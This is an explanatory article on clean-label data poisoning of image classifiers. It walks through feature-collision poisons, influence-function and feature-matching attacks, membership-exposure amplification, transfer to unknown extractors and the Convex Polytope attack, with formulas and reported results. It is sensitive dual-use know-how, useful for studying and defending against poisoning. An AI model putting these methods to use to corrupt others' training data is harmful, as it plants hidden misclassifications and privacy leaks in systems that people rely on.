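# Pretrained models in clean-label data poisoning: how attackers predict the features a victim will learn

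## What is clean-label poisoning, and why does the attacker need a model?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that ordinary training produces a faulty model. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still looks correctly labeled to a person. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

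Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. They take an ordinary picture of a dog, change its pixels by amounts too small to notice, and post the result on a website. A program that gathers training images downloads it, and a person correctly labels it "dog". The victim (whoever trains a model on that collection) gets a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish as well as before, except that it labels this one fish as a dog. The fish photograph is the attacker's target, and the unaltered dog picture is the base image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named this kind of attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* and stressed that it requires no inside access to the collecting or the labelling. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) describe the same scheme against a luggage scanner,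 where the target is the attacker's own bag and the attacker wants it labelled "safe".

An attacker can poison data passively by leaving files on the web for a scraper to find. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from active insertion, in which an outsider sends samples directly to whoever assembles the data, for example by emailing a company with a spam filter. Passive poisoning can reach very large datasets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains have lapsed. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work showing that someone who bought such domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in the case of LAION-400M.

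### Labels and triggers

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also chooses the label. This makes the task almost trivial, because they can insert the fish photograph itself, labelled "dog", and a deep network is flexible enough to memorise it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls some training examples but not their labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats this as a limit on the attacker's capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The limit is realistic wherever someone else does the labelling. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a malware author who submits a file to a malware detector's training set. The engineers who train the detector decide whether to label the file malicious.

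Researchers limit how much an attacker may change any pixel, because a computer cannot optimise for whether an image still fits its label to a human eye. This limit is called the perturbation budget. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers clean-label and dirty-label attacks with one definition, which sets one bound on changes to the inputs and another on changes to the labels. A label bound of zero gives a clean-label attack, and an input bound of zero gives label flipping, where only the labels change. A separate limit applies to how many examples the attacker may alter, usually a small percentage of the training set.

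Attacks also differ in what the attacker does after training. The fish example is a triggerless attack, in which the victim's model misclassifies one chosen, unmodified input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a pattern, called the trigger, and tries to make the model assign any input containing it to one target class. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, give the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol.

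For a triggerless attack, the attacker must know the target in advance but needs no control over it, so the target can be a competitor's email. A backdoor works on images the attacker has never seen, but the attacker must be able to add the trigger to them when the model is used. The clean-label condition makes a backdoor harder to plant because the poisoned images really do belong to the target class. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trigger therefore has to compete with all the genuine evidence for the label. A model that can recognise a dog by its ears gains little from relying on a faint pattern as well.

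Researchers measure both triggerless and backdoor attacks by their attack success rate, but they calculate it differently for each. In a triggerless trial, the attacker makes poisons for one target, a victim model is trained on them, and the attack either succeeds or fails on that target. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) divides successes by attempts and counts a success only when the victim assigns the target to the class the attacker chose. For backdoors, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate as the probability that a test input carrying the trigger is classified as the target class. A single trained model can therefore yield a backdoor success rate of 50%, whereas a triggerless rate of 50% means that half of a series of separate attempts worked. In both cases, the attacker also wants accuracy on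 clean inputs to stay the same, since a visible drop would reveal the poisoning.

### Features and the three ways to train

A deep image classifier can be split into a feature extractor and a linear last layer. The feature extractor, usually everything before the last layer, turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $f(x)$, called features. In InceptionV3, one of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, this vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer gives each class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

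Two images with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same scores, however different they look to a person, as long as the last layer's weights are not too large. Feature collision uses this by perturbing a base image until its features nearly match the target's. To do this, the attacker needs to know $f$, and whether they can know it depends largely on how the victim trains.

In linear transfer learning, the victim takes a pretrained model, freezes its feature extractor and trains only a new linear classifier on top. Shafahi and colleagues describe this as common in industry when data are scarce. The poisons can move the boundary that the last layer draws between classes, but they cannot change the features. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), calls this arrangement "fine-tuning". In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts from pretrained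 weights but updates every layer, so the features start where the attacker may expect them and then change, partly in response to the poisons. A victim who trains from scratch starts from random weights, so the features that the attacker hopes to exploit do not yet exist when the attacker makes the poisons.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker wants to choose perturbations such that a model trained on the perturbed data makes a particular mistake. Let the training set hold $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let the attacker add a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to each of the first $P$ of them. Write $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$, a number that is small when the network's output for the image $x$ agrees with the label $y$. For a target image $x^t$ and the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$ that the attacker wants for it, the problem that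 Geiping and colleagues pose comes to this:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \ell\big(x^t,\,y^{\text{adv}};\,\theta(\Delta)\big) \quad \text{where } \theta(\Delta) \text{ is the } \theta \text{ that minimises} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta\big)$$

No entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed the perturbation budget, and $\Delta_i$ is zero for every image outside the attacker's share.

The right-hand part, the inner problem, is the victim's training, which finds weights that fit the data, including the poisons, to their correct labels. The left-hand part, the outer problem, is the attacker's goal for those weights. A nested problem like this is called bilevel. The target appears only in the outer problem. The victim never trains on it, and the attacker can influence its classification only through $\theta(\Delta)$, the weights that the poisoned data produce. According to the survey *Data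 Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the same bilevel form adapts to backdoors. The outer loss then runs over many inputs that carry the trigger, with the target class as the desired label.

Researchers have solved versions of this problem directly for simple models such as support vector machines, which separate classes with a single optimal boundary. The direct approach does not work for deep networks. To improve a poison, the attacker needs to know how a small change to one of its pixels would alter the finished weights. Those weights depend on every training step, so the calculation has to run backwards through all of them. In Huang and colleagues' setting, a full run takes roughly 100,000 steps, and they note that numerical error builds up as the chain lengthens. Memory is also a constraint because the calculation must keep track of the intermediate states. Changing the pixels also changes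 the finished weights, so the attacker has to train again before changing them again.

The attacker also does not know which training run to solve for, and more computing power would not change that. The victim's software randomly chooses the initial weights, shuffles the data into batches, and often crops or flips the images. Poisons that are perfect for one run could therefore fail on the next. Huang and colleagues argue that finding poisons that work across networks with different initial weights matters more than finding an exact solution for one model.

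The attacker therefore replaces the unknown $\theta(\Delta)$ with the fixed weights of a pretrained model, or of a surrogate model they trained themselves, and solves an easier problem. In feature collision, they look for a perturbation that brings a dog picture's features close to those of the fish. In gradient matching, they look for a perturbation that makes training on the dog picture push the weights in the direction that would mislabel the fish. Goldblum and colleagues regard feature collision as a heuristic for the two-level problem and group gradient matching with the methods that tackle it directly, although gradient matching also only approximates a solution. With either method, the attacker is predicting that the victim's trained network will respond to the poisons much as the pretrained or surrogate model does.

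### What the attacker may know

How good that prediction can be depends on what the attacker holds. Four cases cover most of the published attacks, from the most knowledge of the model to the least:

- The attacker has the victim's own feature extractor. Shafahi and colleagues defend this assumption on the ground that many developers reuse a few standard networks, such as ResNet or Inception models pretrained on the public ImageNet photographs. An attacker can download the same file.
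- The attacker has surrogates trained on similar data. In the procedure that Cinà and colleagues describe, the attacker collects a dataset resembling the victim's, trains a model on it, crafts poisons against that model with full access to its weights, and relies on the poisons to transfer.
- The attacker has only a general public model, which nobody has adapted to the victim's task. *Diversity Matters* (2026) is a recent example, although its backdoor attack is dirty-label. There the attacker uses a public pretrained encoder, another name for a feature extractor, merely to decide which images to poison.
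- The attacker has no model. Yang and colleagues derive a backdoor trigger from a formula about the statistics of natural images, and assume only that the victim's task is to classify such images.

Knowing the victim's model is different from knowing the training data or being able to change it. Suciu and colleagues' framework scores an attacker separately on the input features they can read, the learning algorithm they know, the training examples they have, and the features they can modify. Shafahi and colleagues give their attacker the victim's network and its parameters but no knowledge of the training data. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* has the complete clean training set but knows nothing about the victim's architecture, starting weights or training procedure. Yang and colleagues need neither model nor data to design their trigger, but their attacker must still obtain images from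 the target class and put altered versions into the victim's training set. Cinà and colleagues also consider knowledge of the test inputs separately. Triggerless attacks require this knowledge because the attacker builds the poisons around one exact target.

Attackers are usually classed as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to what they know, but authors define these terms differently. In work on clean-label poisoning, a white-box attacker typically knows the victim's pretrained weights, a grey-box attacker knows only the architecture (the arrangement of layers, without the learned numbers), and a black-box attacker knows neither. Under NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker also knows the training data and the hyperparameters (the settings that govern training), while an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the data is grey-box. By that standard the attack of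 Shafahi and colleagues is grey-box, though Schwarzschild and colleagues list it as white-box. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, a white-box attacker can even see the parameters at every iteration of training.

In the narrower sense, an attacker with the victim's own extractor is white-box. An attacker with surrogate models is grey-box if the surrogates share the victim's architecture and black-box otherwise. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, says that black-box attackers make up for their lack of access through transfer from surrogates. Attackers with only a general public model, or with none, are also black-box. When the victim trains from scratch, there are no pretrained weights to know, so an attacker can ordinarily be grey-box at best. Geiping and colleagues assume such an attacker, who knows the victim's architecture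 but not the initial weights, the order of the batches or the random changes that the victim's software makes to the images.

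## How is a poison made when the attacker has the victim's feature extractor?

Linear transfer learning is the easiest case for a white-box attacker. With the frozen extractor $f$ in hand, the attacker can compute exactly the features that the victim's last layer will receive for any picture, and only that last layer remains to be predicted. Shafahi and colleagues designed feature collision for this situation. With $x^t$ for the target and $x^b$ for the base image, the poison $p$ is the solution of

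$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(x^t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x^b\|_2^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's features and the target's features. The second is the squared distance between the candidate's pixels and the base image's pixels, which keeps the picture looking like a dog. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger $\beta$ gives a cleaner-looking poison whose features match the target's less closely.

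The formula doesn't include the victim's training data or the last layer's weights, so the attacker assumes that any last layer trained on the poison will classify the target the same way as the poison.

### The two alternating steps

The attacker starts from the base image and repeats two steps. The forward step changes the current image $x$ to bring its features closer to the target's:

$$\hat{x}=x-\lambda\,\nabla_x\|f(x)-f(x^t)\|_2^2$$

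The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the feature distance would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker moves each pixel in the opposite direction, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the move. Computing the gradient requires working backwards through every layer of $f$, so the attacker needs the extractor's weights for this step.

The backward step pulls the image back towards the base:

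$$x\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\hat{x}+\lambda\beta\,x^b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

This is a weighted average of the image just computed, $\hat{x}$, and the base image, $x^b$. If $\lambda\beta$ were 1, every pixel would move halfway back to its original value. The step doesn't need the network, because an exact formula gives the best compromise between staying at $\hat{x}$ and returning to $x^b$. Shafahi and colleagues stop after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the poison and target are closer in feature space than any two training images.

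They also tried replacing the second term of the objective with a perturbation budget. After each forward step, this version clips every pixel to within 2/255 of its value in the base image.

### How far a small perturbation reaches

It may seem odd that changes too small to see can carry a dog's features all the way to a fish's. A toy calculation shows how. Take a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a single feature that adds up all the pixels, each multiplied by either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 2/255 and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then adds about 0.000078 to the feature, and together they add

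$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times\tfrac{2}{255}\approx 0.78$$

If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled, and the feature would typically have moved by about 0.008, a hundred times less. The attacker does better by knowing the signs of the weights. In a deep network, the gradient provides this information, because the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum for small changes.

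With weights of the same size, doubling the number of pixels doubles the possible shift. This fits a remark by Shafahi and colleagues that any base image works but higher-resolution ones need fewer rounds.

While testing an earlier attack, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measured how far their altered training images moved in pixel space and in the feature space of an Inception network. In pixel space, the images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In feature space, they moved by about as much as the average distance there.

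The toy calculation shows how far a small perturbation can move an image in feature space, but not that the attack works. With a single feature, the attack would usually fail. The classifier is then a threshold with, for example, fish above it and dogs below. To classify a poison labelled "dog" in the middle of the fish correctly, the threshold would have to move above it, which would misclassify every fish in between as a dog. Training would usually leave the poison misclassified instead, because one wrong image gives a lower loss.

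### Why the target follows the poison

With thousands of features, the boundary between the classes is a flat surface in a space of thousands of dimensions. It can usually tilt enough to put one otherwise misclassified point on the correct side while keeping nearly all the others where they belong.

Before retraining, the poison lies on the fish side, next to the target, and a clean classifier would call it a fish. Its label says "dog", so it adds a large loss, and training reduces that loss by turning the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target is not in the training set, so no term in the loss holds it in place. Let $s(x)=w\cdot f(x)+c$ be the dog score minus the fish score, so that a positive value means "dog". Then

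$$s(x^t)\;\geq\;s(p)-\|w\|\,\|f(p)-f(x^t)\|$$

The classifier therefore labels the target a dog whenever the distance between the target's features and the poison's is less than $s(p)/\|w\|$, the poison's distance from the new boundary.

The attack therefore works only if the victim's trained model fits the poison with some margin and the poison's features stay close to the target's in the network the victim uses. When the victim uses a frozen extractor that the attacker also has, the attacker can ensure the second condition by measuring the gap between the features before releasing the poison, but the first condition depends on the victim's data.

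### The dog-and-fish test

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, pretrained on ImageNet, with every layer frozen except the last. The victim trained a new last layer to separate dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. The researchers removed test images that also appeared in the training set and used each of the remaining 1,099 as the target once. In every trial, they made one poison, added it to the training set and retrained the last layer from random weights.

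All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The poisoned classifiers gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%, and by 0.4% in the worst case. The version that limited changes to 2/255 per pixel also succeeded every time.

The boundary moved much as expected from the argument above. Shafahi and colleagues compared the last layer's weight vector with and without the poison and found an average angle of 23 degrees. Most of the rotation happened in the first pass through the training data, which suggests that the attack does not depend on the victim training for long or choosing good settings. Because accuracy fell so little, a rotation of that size must be mostly along directions in which ordinary dog and fish images hardly vary. Koh and Liang noticed the same thing in their own attack, which perturbed the training image along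 a direction of low variance and made the model overfit in that direction.

Shafahi and colleagues write that their 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights, one per feature, and the training set held 1,801 images including the poison. With more weights than images and no duplicate images, some set of weights fits every training label, so the victim was certain to overfit and to fit the poison. The experiment therefore tested whether the collisions were close enough, and they were for every target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later recorded success rates of 28.4% on easy targets and 1.2% on hard ones with another frozen extractor.

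Adding classes does not necessarily protect the victim, because each new class adds 2,048 weights. When Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat images to the training set, the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they sampled, and clean accuracy was 96.4%.

Having fewer examples than features is also common in practice. In few-shot classification, the victim puts a simple classifier on top of a large pretrained model and gives the classifier only a few labelled examples per class. *FCert* (2024), which proposes a defence for such classifiers, describes the threat using nearly the same objective as Shafahi and colleagues, but without squaring the distances.

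### An earlier attack that models the training

Koh and Liang had already attacked the same network on the same dog-and-fish task, by a route closer to the original bilevel problem. Freezing all but the last layer reduces the victim's training to logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and its response to a small change in the data can be estimated without retraining. The estimate comes from influence functions, a tool from statistics. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, and a target $x^t$ whose correct label is $y^t$, the effect of changing the pixels of $x$ on the loss at the target is proportional to

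$$-\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x^t,y^t;\hat\theta)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the trained weights. The last factor measures how the gradient of the training image's loss with respect to the weights changes when the image's pixels change. The middle factor, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, converts that change into a shift in the trained weights, taking the other training images into account. The first factor converts the shift into a change in the loss at the target. Koh and Liang moved each pixel in the direction that raised this loss, retrained the last layer, and repeated.

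The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang flipped the prediction on 335 of those 591 (57%) by altering a single training image. Altering two images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% with that 57%, but the two attacks had different constraints. Koh and Liang altered one of the 1,800 images already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. Koh and Liang also required the altered image to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, a tighter limit than 2/255. Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change, so their result is better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a practical attack.

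Feature collision also requires less of the attacker. The matrix $H$ is an average over the victim's whole training set, so Koh and Liang's attacker must have that data and retrain after every round. An attacker using feature collision needs the extractor, one target and one base image.

With the influence calculation, an attacker can find which training images are worth altering. Koh and Liang found that ambiguous images worked best, such as a picture containing both a dog and a fish, because the model was unsure of them and they already had a large effect on its weights. The method can also attack several targets at once. By altering that one picture, they flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog. They expected such attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

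### Lowering accuracy on everything

An attacker who knows the extractor can also try to lower the classifier's overall accuracy, which is called an indiscriminate attack. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker the frozen extractor, the training data and the training procedure. The victim trained a last layer on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. One extractor had been pretrained on the same images without their labels, and another on ImageNet.

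Their starting point was a method called gradient cancelling. The attacker first picks a set of last-layer weights $\hat\omega$ that classifies badly, then looks for poisons that would make training come to rest there. If $\mu$ stands for the clean data and $\nu$ for the poisons, the condition is

$$\nabla_\omega\,\ell(f(\mu);\hat\omega)+\nabla_\omega\,\ell(f(\nu);\hat\omega)=0$$

The clean data push the weights away from $\hat\omega$, and the poisons must push back exactly as hard.

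When Lu and colleagues optimised the images directly, with no limit on their appearance, the attack was severe. But the poisons were noise, with pixel values up to a hundred times the normal range or more. Limiting the images to normal values and penalising their distance from real pictures removed most of the effect. Lu and colleagues therefore split the problem into stages. They chose the bad weights, then worked out which feature vectors $\zeta$ would hold the last layer there, and only then looked for images with those features:

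$$\min_{\nu}\;\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|f(\nu)-\zeta\|_2^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|\mu'-\nu\|_2^2$$

Here $\mu'$ is the set of clean pictures from which the poisons start, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. Lu and colleagues call this method feature matching. It is feature collision with a calculated vector in place of the target's features, and it uses the same forward and backward steps. To make the match easier, they start each poison from the training picture whose features are nearest to the desired ones.

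The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 1,500 poisons (3% of the training set) join the clean data.

| Poisons | Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-10 (clean accuracy 89.71%) | Extractor pretrained on ImageNet (clean accuracy 93.03%) |
|---|---|---|
| Images optimised directly, no limit | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images optimised directly, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Desired features inserted directly, without images | 36.61 | 43.02 |
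| Images made by feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |

The third row shows what the attack would achieve if the matching were perfect, which isn't possible in practice because an attacker supplies pictures and cannot insert features. With the first extractor, feature matching achieves only about a sixth of that effect. Loosening the penalty on appearance raised the loss to 14.37 points but made the noise easy to see. The 21.53 in the last column also overstates the attack's effect, because about 12% of those poisons had pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues removed them, the loss fell to 7.21 points.

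An attacker can know exactly which features they want and still fail to find acceptable pictures that have them. Lu and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since small pixel changes easily produce large feature changes, and leave the explanation open. This is probably partly because it is easier to move an image far in feature space than to move it to a particular point. In the dog-and-fish attack, the attacker aimed for the feature vector of a real photograph, so at least one image was known to produce it. A calculated vector $\zeta$ might not be the feature vector of any natural picture, let alone one that looks like the chosen base image.

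An indiscriminate attack also has a harder goal than a triggerless one. It has to make the decision boundary wrong for thousands of test images despite the influence of 50,000 clean examples, while a triggerless attack only has to move the boundary around one point. In *SaTML Rebuttal*, their replies to the paper's reviewers, Lu and colleagues point out that freezing the extractor helps triggerless attackers and hinders indiscriminate ones. They also tried an existing attack that perturbs every training image. It lowered accuracy by 74.84 points for a network trained from scratch, but by only 7.55 points for a last layer on a frozen extractor.

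The limits on appearance can also affect how well poisons survive an automated defence, not just human inspection. The replies describe a test of Sever, which discards training examples with unusual gradients. Sever reduced the damage from the unlimited images from 29.54 points to 1.10, but reduced the damage from feature matching only from 6.30 to 5.60.

### Exposing who is in the training data

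Feature collision can also be used to attack privacy. In membership inference, an attacker queries a trained model to find out whether a particular example was in its training data. This could reveal that a person's medical record was used to train a model for a certain disease. The usual clue is the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on training examples. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, used poisons to widen the gap in confidence between training examples and others for one chosen class.

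Suppose the class is "airplane". The attacker takes pictures from other classes and perturbs each one, within a budget of 16/255, until its features nearly match those of some airplane. A ship altered in this way still looks like a ship and keeps its correct label, but the classifier on top of the frozen extractor now receives many airplane-like feature vectors labelled as something else. The features that airplanes share no longer separate them from the altered pictures, so the classifier can fit the data only by memorising details of the individual airplanes in the training set. This makes those airplanes distinguishable from airplanes outside it. The attacker needs only the extractor and pictures similar to the victim's training data.

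Chen and colleagues measured exposure as the probability that a random training image gets a higher membership score than a random image from outside the training set, so 0.5 is chance. On STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, adding 400 poisons to 4,000 clean images raised this probability from 0.578 to 0.876, averaged across classes, when the extractor was Xception. Test accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.8%. The effect varied widely, and with one extractor on a dataset of celebrity faces, the probability barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.713.

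The average also overstates the leak for any one individual. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of outsiders, Chen and colleagues found that the share of STL-10 members correctly identified rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. An attacker could guess membership much better overall, but could identify few members with confidence.

As in the dog-and-fish test, the attack depends on overfitting. On CIFAR-10, again with Xception, poisoning raised the exposure figure from 0.642 to 0.868. When the victim trained with a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, the poisoned model's figure was 0.514. The attack also depends on the extractor staying fixed. When the victim updated the extractor's weights too, the clean-label poisons had almost no effect.

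Chen and colleagues say a primary limitation of their clean-label attack is that the attacker must know the extractor. A test in the replies by Lu and colleagues gives an idea of how much that knowledge matters. Their unlimited poisons lowered accuracy by 29.54 points with their ResNet-18 extractor, but by 6.23 points when the victim used a pretrained ResNet-50 on the same task.

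## How do attackers cope when the victim's feature extractor is unknown?

A perturbation that moves an image far in one network's feature space may barely move it in another's. Extending the toy calculation with 10,000 pixels shows why. There, the attacker moved a feature by about 0.78 by pushing each pixel in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Suppose they took those signs from a surrogate. The victim's feature has weights of the same size, but their signs match the surrogate's on only a fraction $q$ of the pixels. Matching pixels raise the victim's feature and the others lower it, so it moves by

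$$\big(q-(1-q)\big)\times 0.78=(2q-1)\times 0.78$$

With $q=0.6$, the feature moves by about 0.16, a fifth of the intended distance. With $q=0.5$, the value expected by chance, it doesn't move at all, so a poison that collides with the target in the surrogate's feature space would stay near its base image in the victim's.

Networks can also differ in a way that does not hinder the attacker. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates. One has features $f(x)$ and last-layer weights $w$, and the other has features $Q^{-1}f(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. A change to the pixels, such as a poison, affects both outputs identically, while a change made directly to one network's features usually fails on the other. If $f(p)=f(x^t)$, then $Q^{-1}f(p)=Q^{-1}f(x^t)$,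 so an exact collision survives the change of coordinates, although $Q^{-1}$ may increase the distance between features that only nearly match. The attack fails when the victim responds to different patterns in the pixels.

### Why features transfer at all

Separately trained networks tend to respond to similar patterns. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are test images perturbed so that an already trained model misclassifies them. Models that the attacker never used also misclassify many of these images.

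Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. For two simple networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found on average about 44 perturbations per image, at right angles to one another, that each fooled the first network. About 25 of them also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the second network 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, a type closer to modern image classifiers, they found about 15 such perturbations per image, and only about two transferred. For most pairs of models they tested, the distance between the two decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from a test image to either boundary, so a perturbation that goes well past one boundary will probably cross the other.

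In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this agreement to non-robust features in the data, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. People can't see these patterns, but training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them. To show that the patterns are useful, they perturbed CIFAR-10 images until a standard network assigned them to another class, then relabeled each image with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, against 10% for guessing. When each original class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content misled the network, accuracy was 43.7%.

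Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. A feature-collision poison exploits the same sensitivity to invisible patterns, but its patterns come from the target's class while its label matches the image's visible content.

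Some perturbations don't rely on patterns that models share. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between models and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models. An attacker therefore has to find perturbations that exploit features networks share rather than features specific to one surrogate.

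How the victim's extractor was trained may matter more than its architecture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared supervised networks, which learn from labels, with self-supervised ones, which learn from the images alone. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even when they shared an architecture. An attacker with supervised surrogates might therefore fail against a self-supervised extractor. The poisoning experiments described below don't test this, because every surrogate and victim in them was a supervised classifier.

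Networks trained on similar data also develop similar weaknesses, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). A network often represents more concepts than its feature vector has entries, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and raising one changes the others. Attackers can exploit this interference. Correlations in the training data determine which concepts overlap, which is why similar data leads to similar weaknesses. In artificial tasks where the researchers could control the overlap, the share of attacks that transferred between two networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature directions came to match.

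*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), which covers both poisoning and adversarial examples, identifies the alignment of the surrogate's and victim's gradients as one condition for transfer. In the toy calculation, this alignment equals $2q-1$, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. Another condition is the size of the victim's gradients with respect to its input, which depends on the victim's complexity.

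Poisons are harder to transfer to an unknown model than adversarial examples are. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that an adversarial example is aimed at a decision boundary that is unknown but fixed, while a poison is aimed at one that the victim will learn later, from data that include the poison. The poisoner also can't query the victim's model to check whether the attack is working.

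### Surrounding the target instead of hitting it

The obvious response to an unknown extractor is to collide with the target in several surrogates at once, in the hope that the victim's extractor resembles them. Let $f_1,\dots,f_m$ be the surrogates' extractors and $p_1,\dots,p_k$ the poisons. The attacker then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|f_i(p_j)-f_i(x^t)\|^2}{\|f_i(x^t)\|^2}$$

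The denominator stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum.

Zhu and colleagues found two problems with matching a poison's features to the target's in several surrogate networks. First, each poison has to match hundreds or thousands of feature values in every surrogate, and the optimisation often achieves this by making parts of the target visible in the poison image. When they attacked a photograph of a fish using pictures of hooks, a fish's tail became visible in one poison and almost a whole fish in another. Second, the match tends to fail in a network that was not among the surrogates.

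They therefore proposed Convex Polytope, an attack in which the poisons surround the target in feature space and may stay some distance from it. The attacker solves

$$\min_{p,\,a}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{ij}\,f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(x^t)\|^2}\qquad\text{where } a_{ij}\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{ij}=1$$

while keeping every poison within the perturbation budget. For each surrogate $i$, the numbers $a_{ij}$ define a weighted average of the poisons' features, and the attacker wants some such average to equal the target's features. The set of all possible averages is called the convex hull. For two poisons it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a filled triangle. The weights may differ from one surrogate to the next, so the target can lie at different places in the hull.

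The attack relies on a proof by Zhu and colleagues that the target's features lie in the convex hull of the poisons' features if and only if every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to a class also assigns the target to that class.

One half of the proof takes a line. As before, let $s(x)=w\cdot f(x)+c$ be the score of the poisons' class minus that of the target's true class. If $f(x^t)=\sum_j a_j f(p_j)$ and the weights add up to 1, then

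$$s(x^t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,s(p_j)$$

An average of positive numbers is positive, so if the victim puts all the poisons in their labelled class, it also puts the target there. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each rival class in turn. The other half of the argument covers a target outside the hull. A flat boundary between the target and the nearest point of the hull, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the target from all the poisons, so at least one linear classifier fits the poisons and still gets the target right.

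Placing poisons on both sides of a target helps an attacker more than placing them closer to it. Suppose the target is at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space. Poisons at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) trap it, because no straight line can have both of them on one side and their midpoint on the other. Poisons at (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1) are closer, at a distance of about 0.32 instead of 1, but they don't trap the target, because the vertical line x = 0.15 separates them from it.

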